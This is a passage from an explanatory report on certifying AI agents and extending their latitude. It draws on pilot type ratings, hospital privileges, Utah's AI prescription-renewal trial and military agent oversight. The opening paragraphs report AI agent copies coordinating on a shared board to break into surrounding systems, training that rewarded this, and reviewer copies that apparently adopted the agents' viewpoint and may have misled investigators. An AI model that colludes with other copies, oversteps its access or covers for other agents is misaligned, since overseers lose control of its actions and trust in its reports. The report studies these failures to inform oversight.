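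METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the conduct arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes they carried the habit over to situations where it had not allowed teamwork. Training then rewarded some of this behaviour. METR did not test this explanation. It also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so nobody knows how far they would have gone.

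The investigation was itself vulnerable to flaws shared between copies. METR had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR found that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had misled the investigators.

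OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between them. That combination may be rare when customers use the models, but the messages had started two months before the incident, and researchers told METR that the models involved generally tended to set up such boards.

### Copies that do not act alike

Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the board, although nearly all of those that did were copies of one model. Whether an agent took part depended largely on its task. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Agents that had already seen the code, and thought this disqualified them, were also easier to recruit for experiments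 that might ruin their own runs.

Instructions can change conduct even more. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model breaks into surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an independent reproduction, found that agents contacted other agents much more often when one added sentence told them they had been trained to collaborate, though it describes this evidence as crude.

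An agent's record applies to a particular combination of weights, instructions, memory and type of task. Results from copies that repair software are weak evidence of how well a copy will negotiate with suppliers, even if the same company provides the model. Giving copies different instructions may also make them less likely to fail together, but a user would have to measure by how much, since a fault in the weights could cause failures however the instructions are worded.

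Different models vary in conduct more than the studies of shared errors might suggest. Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions may still differ in whether they follow a crowd. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave several models the same impossible tasks, along with a forged permission to break a rule or reports that other agents had broken it. The models responded differently. Anthropic's Fable reported the problem and stopped, and it did not cross the protected boundary in any valid run. If a few hundred of the agents on OpenAI's board had behaved like that, the attack might have spread more slowly.

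Officers are not independent observations either. They attend the same schools, learn the same doctrine and please the same kinds of superior. Armies want this, because strangers with a common training can work together from the first day. The drawback showed in 1942, when American submarine captains went to war after the same exercises had taught them all to fear detection above everything. If that training made 100 captains' results correlate at 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as nine independent results, the same as 100 copies with that correlation.

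But the captains still differed, so the Navy could replace the cautious Donald McGregor with his bolder second in command. If all copies of an AI agent hesitate in the same situation, an organisation can't solve the problem by replacing one copy with another. It has to change the instructions, retrain the model or switch to a different one, and then start testing the result.

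## Do pilot type ratings and hospital credentialing offer a template for certifying AI agents?

Airlines and hospitals offer a usable pattern for certifying AI agents. Both examine a person, supervise that person's first real work, and limit the resulting permission to one type of aircraft or a list of procedures. Utah has been trying something similar since January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions. But examiners of pilots and doctors can assume that a candidate has ordinary human competence and will be the same person next month, and neither assumption is safe for a model.

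### From a licence to the captain's seat

To fly for a US airline, a pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, though military pilots can qualify with 750. The certificate covers flying in general. To fly a particular airliner, the pilot also needs a type rating, which is permission to fly that type of aircraft.

The airline teaches pilots the aircraft's systems in a classroom, then drills them on its procedures in a simulator. In the check flight that follows, an examiner simulates engine failures and forces the pilot to abandon landings. The best simulators are so realistic that US rules let a pilot earn the rating entirely in them, so the pilot's first landing in the real aircraft may be with passengers on board.

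A check pilot, an experienced captain approved to supervise, sits in the other seat for that landing. Pilots new to a jet normally fly about 25 hours this way, and then have 120 days to log 100 hours on the type. An airline generally may not roster two pilots together until at least one of them has 75 hours on the type. After that, captains take a proficiency check every year, with a further check or simulator session about six months later. A check pilot also rides along on an ordinary flight once a year.

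Pilots who move to a variant of the same type take a shorter course. Regulators compare the two aircraft and set the training the differences require, from reading a bulletin to practicing in a simulator. The Boeing 757 and 767 share a type rating.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this shortcut can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and some airlines gave them about an hour's course on a tablet. The course did not mention that Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the software acted on false readings, killing 346 people. US prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA group that had set the training, and the FAA required simulator sessions before the MAX flew again. The FAA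 had relied on Boeing's account of how little had changed, and buyers of an updated AI model similarly rely on the developer's account.

### Permission for named procedures

An American doctor spends about four years at medical school and at least three in residency, practising under supervision. Most then sit a specialist board's examination. Before appointing a doctor, a hospital carries out checks called credentialing. It confirms the degree, training and licence with the bodies that issued them, and searches a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.

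The hospital then grants privileges, which are permissions for named procedures. A surgeon may have permission to remove gallbladders but not to operate on the pancreas. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a period of close review for each new privilege. A colleague may watch the first few operations or check the records afterwards. The hospital then reviews data on every doctor's work at regular intervals and decides every two or three years whether to renew the appointment.

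A surgeon who changes hospitals after twenty years goes through close review again. The surgeon's record helps with the appointment, but the new hospital still wants to see the surgeon work with its own staff and equipment. The same applies when an AI agent that has done well for one customer starts working for another.

### What check flights and board examinations predict

Crashes are too rare to show whether pilots who do well on check flights crash less often. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people, after the captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning. The next American airliner crash with dozens of deaths came almost sixteen years later. The Colgan captain had failed several check flights and passed on later attempts, and the airline did not know about all the failures when it hired him.

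One captain's case is weak evidence, but retakes make any test less reliable. If weak candidates have an even chance of passing on each attempt, about 88 in 100 will pass within three tries. An AI developer can have a model retake a test far more often, adjusting the model each time.

Congress responded to the crash by extending the 1,500-hour requirement to first officers, although both Colgan pilots already had more than that. Experience does seem to matter. In a 2003 study in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, Guohua Li and colleagues followed 3,306 commuter and air-taxi pilots, who had 66 crashes over about ten years. Pilots who started with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57 per cent lower crash risk than those with fewer, and the benefit levelled off after about 10,000. Part of the difference may come from weaker pilots leaving the profession before they reach 5,000 hours.

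Pilots also know roughly what a check flight will contain. In a 2013 *Human Factors* study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the effect on 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded promptly and much alike when stalls, wind shear and engine failures came in the form familiar from training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A predictable test therefore measured something closer to maximum than to typical performance. Some airlines now reduce the problem by recording how pilots fly certain manoeuvres before they practise them in a session.

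Medicine has better outcome data than aviation because patients die far more often than airliners crash. Bradley Gray and colleagues (2024) followed about 6,900 newly trained hospital doctors through some 455,000 hospital stays of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine board's examination were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. About 3.5 per cent of patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during residency showed no such link with patient deaths. Several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the examination, and the board had an interest in the result.

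Instructors' observations had been the better guide among Army cadets, but there the outcome was another superior's opinion. Gray and colleagues used patient deaths, which don't depend on supervisors' opinions. The examination also tests knowledge that doctors use directly, whereas a cadet's university grades may have little to do with leading a platoon. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that observation always beats testing.

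Observation was better than testing at predicting misconduct. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined with 469 of their former classmates. The disciplined doctors were three times as likely to have a record of unprofessional behaviour at medical school. Grades and test scores predicted discipline much less well.

Watching someone do the job can also be informative. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a weight-loss operation, and other surgeons rated the videos without knowing whose they were. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5 per cent had complications, against 5.2 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. This supports the logic of privileges, since the raters judged the same procedure whose results the researchers counted. With only 20 surgeons, the exact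 figures could easily differ elsewhere.

### Proposals to license software

Some doctors and regulators want to apply the clinical sequence to AI. In *NEJM AI* in 2024, David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel argued that generative AI for clinical use resembles a clinician more than a medical device. They suggested that regulators could borrow from how doctors qualify, including training, examinations and supervised practice. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has made a similar case in several journals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he thinks medicine needs common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise, because licensing arose to protect patients from "uneven training and unproven practitioners".

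State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, includes a model called "physician licensure" among its long-term options. Under this model, the federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then enforce the rules as it does for doctors. Other options include keeping AI under a doctor's supervision and requiring evidence from clinical trials.

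The slides describe these as hypotheses and don't specify how long a digital residency would last or what would end it. The federal part is also uncertain. The Food and Drug Administration took no position on Utah's trial when it began and told reporters that the matter was outside its authority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

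Utah can suspend some rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions and refers people to doctors, applied to use its system to renew prescriptions. It signed a contract with the state in October 2025, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

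A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current medicine. The system compares the label with pharmacy records. It then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Each renewal costs $4. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human doctor.

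The contract follows the pilot's and the surgeon's sequence closely:

| Step | Airline pilot | Surgeon | Utah's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General qualification | Certificate, normally after 1,500 hours | Degree, residency, board examination | Company study of 500 urgent-care cases; state review of the safety plan |
| Limit of permission | One aircraft type | Named procedures | Renewals of 191 listed drugs |
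| First real work | About 25 hours with a check pilot | Close review of first cases | Doctors check 250 patients' renewals before issue and the next 1,000 afterwards |
| Later checks | Yearly checks and simulator sessions | Continuing review | Doctors check 5–10% of renewals a month |
| After a change | Differences training for a variant | Close review of a new procedure | No new count of patients for a new model version |

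Utah's general qualification was the weakest step. In Doctronic's study, which the company's founders co-wrote, its AI and a human clinician gave the same main diagnosis in 81 per cent of urgent-care cases and matching treatment plans in 99.2 per cent. Urgent care also differs from renewals, where the important question is often whether something has changed since the last visit.

Sources disagree on how many cases would be supervised. The contract counts the first 250 patients in total, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review both reported 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The list covers at least nine classes, so the per-class rule would require at least 2,250 checks before the system worked alone. Under the contract's rule, 250 patients with one drug each would average 1.3 patients per drug. The list includes both vitamin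 D and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Good results with vitamins are little evidence about blood thinners, just as an hour in a light aircraft is little preparation for an airliner. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a third version, in which doctors review only a tenth of cases in the second phase.

### What the first results show

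Fierce Healthcare reports the first five months' results, when a doctor still checked every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, who thought the referral appropriate in 69 per cent of those cases and overcautious in the rest. By these figures, doctors agreed with about 85 per cent of the system's decisions.

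Doctronic has publicly quoted a figure of 97 per cent. The company sent the recommendations that the first doctor had queried to a second doctor, and counted every case that either doctor approved. This method can raise the figure but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved cases, and only cases approved by both doctors had counted, the figure could not have exceeded 91 per cent.

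Doctors also disagree with each other, and Utah's slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves, and that most disagreements involved mild risk. This is good evidence that the system makes ordinary decisions much as doctors do. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not see what it had failed to ask about. A check pilot, by contrast, sees the same instruments and runway as the pilot. The state has since ordered an independent review.

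After about three months, nobody had reported a serious incident with the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor had approved every prescription, so this is little evidence of what the system would do alone. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit it. The office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

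Use has been modest. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data, obtained by journalists, showing that the service received 2,317 requests between January and September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. This need not contradict the 72 per cent, since the two figures may count different things and some patients may have given up or failed the identity check. By the rule of three, even 600 renewals without serious harm would only put the upper limit on the rate of such harm at 0.5 per cent. A rate near that would be alarming for blood-pressure tablets that millions of people take for years. The same result in the planned 1,250 reviewed patients would lower the limit to 0.24 per cent.

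### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the trial immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects and interactions and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension for similar reasons.

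State officials refused the next day. They pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal, that the AI asked about the matters the board had listed, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). However, the five-member board that oversees the programme has no doctors (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

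The board compared the system with careful practice, but Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient. If that is the usual alternative, a system that asks eight sets of questions every time could be an improvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this dispute. It considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health record and compares that with the information clinicians normally have. The changes to the trial later listed in the slides included better requirements on health records and the removal of one drug from the list. A trial that compared patients' health a year after renewal by the system or by the ordinary process would answer the question better than counts of agreement.

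Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, accepted that the trial had meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. She also warned that once customers have accepted a tool, the company can change it substantially without the scrutiny it first faced.

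The contract supports her second point. It allows regular updates and the use of clinical results to train the AI further, but its review phases are based on the number of patients, not on the model version. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its refusals overcautious. Such tuning changes the behaviour the doctors had been checking. If an airline changed a pilot's judgement in this way, it would presumably want a check pilot to assess the pilot again.

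Utah has meanwhile announced three more trials, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) dates to 5 October. One covers exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders, another covers prescription renewals, and the third lets an AI prescribe certain acne medicines, which the Doctronic agreement would not allow. All three start with human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new trials use outside evaluators, rank drugs by risk and have clearer terms on liability, which addresses several of the critics' complaints.

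### What a type rating takes for granted

A type rating can be narrow because the pilot already has a broad general qualification. An examiner who tests a pilot on the Airbus A320 does not check whether the pilot would notice that a colleague was drunk, because almost any adult would, and the pilot has also flown for 1,500 hours. An examiner certifying an AI agent for a narrow task can assume less general competence, since a model can complete a thirty-hour task and fail a ten-second one.

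A patient using the AI in Utah might mention, while choosing a pharmacy, that she is pregnant or has been finishing her husband's tablets. A doctor would stop at once. The AI may well do so too, but its success with standard questions is weak evidence that it will. Its examiners therefore have to test ordinary good sense as well as the skill named on the certificate, and nobody has a complete list of what good sense includes.

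A pilot's certificate also belongs to the same person from one yearly check to the next. An AI agent's certificate would have to name the model version, its instructions and its tools, and lapse when any of them changed significantly. The Food and Drug Administration's change-control plans for medical devices offer one way to do this without repeating the whole certification after each change. A short course for variants is reasonable in principle, but after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, no regulator should let the manufacturer alone decide how much has changed.

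Pilots and doctors can also lose their livelihood, which gives them a reason to be careful between checks. In Utah, the licensing division agreed not to act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients can still sue Doctronic, and Becker's reports that the company has malpractice insurance holding the AI to a doctor's standard. That may make the company careful, but the system itself has no licence to lose. Withdrawing the system's permission would also stop all its renewals in the state at once, so officials may be more hesitant to do that than to suspend a single doctor.

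### Examining an AI more often than a person

An examiner could test Utah's system far more thoroughly than anyone can test a pilot or doctor. The 191 drugs on Utah's list form 18,145 possible pairs. Testers could invent ten patients for each pair and run the system through all 181,450 interviews after every update. They could also vary the wording and when a patient mentions a problem, so that the test doesn't become as predictable as the check flights Casner studied.

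Researchers already test doctors in a similar way. Saul Weiner and colleagues (2010) sent actors posing as patients to 111 doctors, who had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. The doctors gave error-free care in 73 per cent of visits with straightforward cases. When the right treatment depended on something in the patient's life, such as being unable to afford a drug, the figure fell to 22 per cent. An AI might do better, and Utah could find out by sending invented patients through the live service without warning. This would also make it harder for the system to recognise a test, provided the invented patients looked real.

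Like flight simulators, such tests can be trusted only if they have been checked against real cases. Engineers have decades of recordings from real aircraft to compare simulators with, but few developers have equivalent data on how patients misremember their medicines or leave things out. Until they do, supervised work with real patients has to cover what the tests miss. That work would reveal more if the reviewing doctors sometimes spoke to the patient themselves before seeing the AI's interview.

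Certification of this kind suits tasks where experts can mostly write down the correct handling in advance. Officers need latitude for when the plan no longer fits, and air forces face the same problem with autonomous aircraft. An airline captain is a closer parallel to an officer, because US rules let a captain depart from any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. A type rating alone does not confer that authority. Captains normally also need at least 1,000 hours as a first officer or in a comparable job, working beside people who can see how they react when something unplanned happens. Utah does not give its AI this authority, and the system must hand any case outside the guidelines to a doctor.

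## How are AI agents being given latitude now?

Armed forces, developers and users are giving AI agents more latitude, mostly one task at a time and usually while a person still checks the work. In October 2026, US Army Cyber Command had a board to decide which tasks an agent could do unsupervised, but people still reviewed all of the agents' work. Developers choose who gets a new model and what it refuses to do, and users set an agent's permissions on their own systems. Few have said how much good work an agent must do before they give it more latitude.

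### The board at Army Cyber Command

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described its method at an Army conference in Washington. According to Ceder, who covered the speech for Military Times, staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may continue with a task alone. Each agent has the same work role as a person in the command and trains for it the same way. Teams of agents check in with human teams every day.

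Like a hospital granting privileges, the board permits an agent to do a particular task after people have watched it do that task. The board also sees agents at work inside its own headquarters, in conditions that a developer's benchmark cannot reproduce. Ceder's account includes no error rate that an agent has to meet, and no rule for what happens to a permission when the model behind the agent changes.

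Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If a person can review the result in a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it, the review takes about twelve days, six times as long as the agent's work. The command would then have to find more reviewers, check only a sample or let the agent work alone. The board is therefore under pressure to give a fast agent more latitude, whatever its record.

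A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used so that investigators can trace a later fault to a particular version.

Other projects may not collect a record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI system. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines from 2021 encourage such monitoring, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an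 early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. According to a summary on the department's website, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and weapons must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

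The directive does not cover Army Cyber Command's agents, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, as Major Cody Nichols (2026) points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. The directive also sets no specific testing rules for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

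A change in policy wording could widen a weapon's latitude without any new evidence of how it performs. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons in service can act fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because policy restricts them. A single order can also change an officer's latitude, but superiors will usually have seen the officer make some independent decisions first.

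The June memorandum addresses the problem of replaced models by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, a developer could not, without approval, change a military agent but keep its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The memorandum also leaves responsibility for AI with commanders and heads of agencies. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz contrast this with accountability to outside regulators.

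Governments have also promised to keep people involved, without saying how. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that no major military operation would rest on an AI's decision alone. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would satisfy the agreement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Either commander could say that a person had decided, but one who approves an operation and leaves each strike to an agent gives it far more latitude than one who confirms every target.

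### Nichols's year-long trials

Nichols, the Air Force cyber officer who proposed treating METR's task results as a qualification record, has a hobby of running dozens of agents in his basement to look for underpriced computer hardware. He gives them a commander's intent and lets them work when he is out of reach. He wants the military to treat agents as subordinates, because a commander who thinks of an agent as a tool may not prepare for it to depart from an order. An agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so the commander who fielded it has to answer for what it does.

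He proposes giving about six officers each a unit of agents and real missions for a year. Ten people would staff each unit, including a lawyer, a technical certifying officer and five noncommissioned officers, and agents would do everything else. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. Officials from the services would test an adjusted model against its missions before a unit received it, and the certifying officers would test it again whenever the commander retrained it. Each unit would save its model versions, its mission orders and the tasks its agents issued, and would record every human intervention.

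These records would be the nearest thing an agent has had to an officer's file, but they would support only modest claims. If a unit ran one mission a day for a year and none failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the agent's failure rate at 0.8 per cent. If the unit changed models every three months, each version would have about 90 missions and an upper limit of about 3 per cent. Six units using the same model would gather evidence faster, but Nichols warns that agents with the same weights can fail together.

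Nichols would also choose officers who already understand both agents and mission command. Good results from them would show what agents can do under skilled commanders, but an ordinary battalion might do worse. He concedes that what he does in his basement does not carry over to combat and that only he audits himself. His year of trials would be more persuasive if the services picked some of the officers at random.

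### Search's manual for surprises

Greg Search, the test pilot, came up with his proposal while supervising an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. On the first live flight of its autonomy software, the agent had to hold an altitude and speed within a mapped area and choose which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

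Existing manuals teach pilots to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. Search thinks this defeats the purpose of an agent, which is to find solutions its operator did not anticipate. He wants one manual for all aircraft that use agents, with risk classified by how hard a task is for the agent, which may differ from how hard it is for a pilot. A pilot with 20 years of supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to move to a stealth bomber. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to bombing missions more easily than to an area of a different shape.

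Search would have simulators map the agent's reliability on each task, and operators would adjust the map for how far the day's conditions differ from the agent's training. The manual would also allow for the operator's attention. A pilot chasing an enemy fighter at full speed may be able to send only one command every five minutes, while an operator on the ground might manage hundreds of aircraft on fixed patrols. The same task would be riskier under the pilot.

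Suppose that a pilot is surprised by every wrong turn an agent makes and by 5 in every 100 of its right ones. The chance that a surprising turn is wrong then depends on how often the agent errs:

| Share of turns the agent gets wrong | Chance that a surprising turn is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 0.2% | 4% |

With the least reliable agent, the pilot should usually override a surprising turn. With the most reliable, an override would nearly always cancel a good decision, though the pilot might still override if a mistake could cause a collision. The table supports Search's case for relying on measured probabilities rather than instinct. But the probabilities come from simulators and test flights, and he accepts that converting them to live combat will not be easy.

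Some Pentagon officials favour judging systems by their record in use. In a letter of 19 October describing the department's new programme for buying autonomous systems, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that such systems "will not be declared ready on paper". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the military will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in larger numbers, but the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

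### What developers hold back

Staged release means giving a model to more people gradually. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and said before releasing the largest that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first to selected organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days can expose a fault as common as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI noticed within three days of releasing the update, but that is too short to reveal rare faults. Staged release also mostly limits how many people use a model, and each customer still has to decide how much the agent may do alone.

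In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. In it, the company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and expects to gradually extend what AIs may do on their own. It treats giving an AI high-stakes power that people could not take back as a much larger step, which calls for extreme caution. For now, it asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight.

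This is close to how an army treats a young officer, but the constitution does not specify what evidence would count or how much Anthropic would need. It also refers to trust in Claude, a name that covers a series of models, so trust earned by one version would have to carry over to the next.

Outsiders may help supply the evidence for giving agents latitude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator who stays for months could watch how a model behaves in the staff's daily work, as a company commander watches a lieutenant. METR spent only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, and its agreement did not cover how the conduct had arisen in training. OpenAI has also supported yearly independent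 audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can also give a model no latitude at all, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some limits on AI agents apply regardless of a model's record. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. In January the Pentagon told its officials to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The underlying dispute is over whether a developer or a commander decides how much latitude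 a military agent gets.

### How users widen an agent's permissions

Some of the best data on ordinary use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default it asks permission before it changes files or runs most commands, but users can switch on automatic approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

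These users seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, much as the Army's manual advises commanders to do in training. But the figures could also reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who dislike it stop, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The data also cannot show whether the added trust was deserved, because a user who interrupts more often may be catching more mistakes or just changing a plan.

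*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether trust earned on one task spreads to others. In the study, 240 people used what appeared to be one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected its accuracy to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

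This isn't necessarily a mistake. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so doing well at grammar is some evidence that a model will do well at travel planning. But a user who gives an agent more latitude on a new task for this reason is relying on a general impression, as the Israeli army may have done when it gave Gonen a regional command.

Participants also changed their minds slowly, at about half the rate implied by Bayes' rule. Suppose a user starts out believing that an agent is right half the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. If nine of the next ten answers are right, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 70 per cent (14 of 20), while someone who updates at half the rate reaches only 60. Slow updating delays trust in a good agent, and it also delays the loss of trust when a new version of the agent is worse. The second delay is more dangerous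 if the user has already switched on automatic approval.

People can still set different limits for different tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday jobs. The students wanted it to ask before emailing a professor, rating this 4.65 on average on a five-point scale. They also trusted it least on that task, at 3.10. They were less wary when it identified the right version of an assignment to submit, where the stakes were higher but they could check the answer themselves.

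The students often regretted letting the agent act without showing them its plan, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. An officer may feel much the same when a lieutenant makes a good decision that was not the lieutenant's to make. The study was small, and because each session lasted about 45 minutes, it shows which decisions new users want to keep for themselves but not how that changes with experience.

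### Authority that depends on reputation

When one agent hands work to another, there may be no person there to judge either agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes rules for such cases. The latitude an agent gets would depend partly on the task. Work that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof, would require little trust in the agent, while open-ended research would require a trusted agent or oversight that takes a lot of work. Actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or sending an email, would need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting the email.

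Under what they call graduated authority, an agent's latitude would also depend on its reputation. An agent with a weak reputation would work under tight limits, such as a cap on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. Reputation would be based on records of finished tasks, signed statements vouching for particular abilities, and measures of how the agent had worked. An agent that delegated part of a job could pass on only the permissions that part required. Any agent could lose permissions it already held if its reputation fell suddenly.

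The scheme would give each agent a file that follows it from one employer to the next, which no agent has now. But a single score would mislead, because some agents may do harder work than others. Suppose one agent fails one in 1,000 easy tasks and one in five hard ones, and takes 990 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. It succeeds on about 99.7 per cent of them. A second agent is just as good at easy tasks and fails only one in ten hard ones, but it takes equal numbers of both, so it succeeds on about 95 per cent. A buyer with a hard task should choose the second agent, but the first would have the better score. Search's classification by difficulty would correct this if the records included it.

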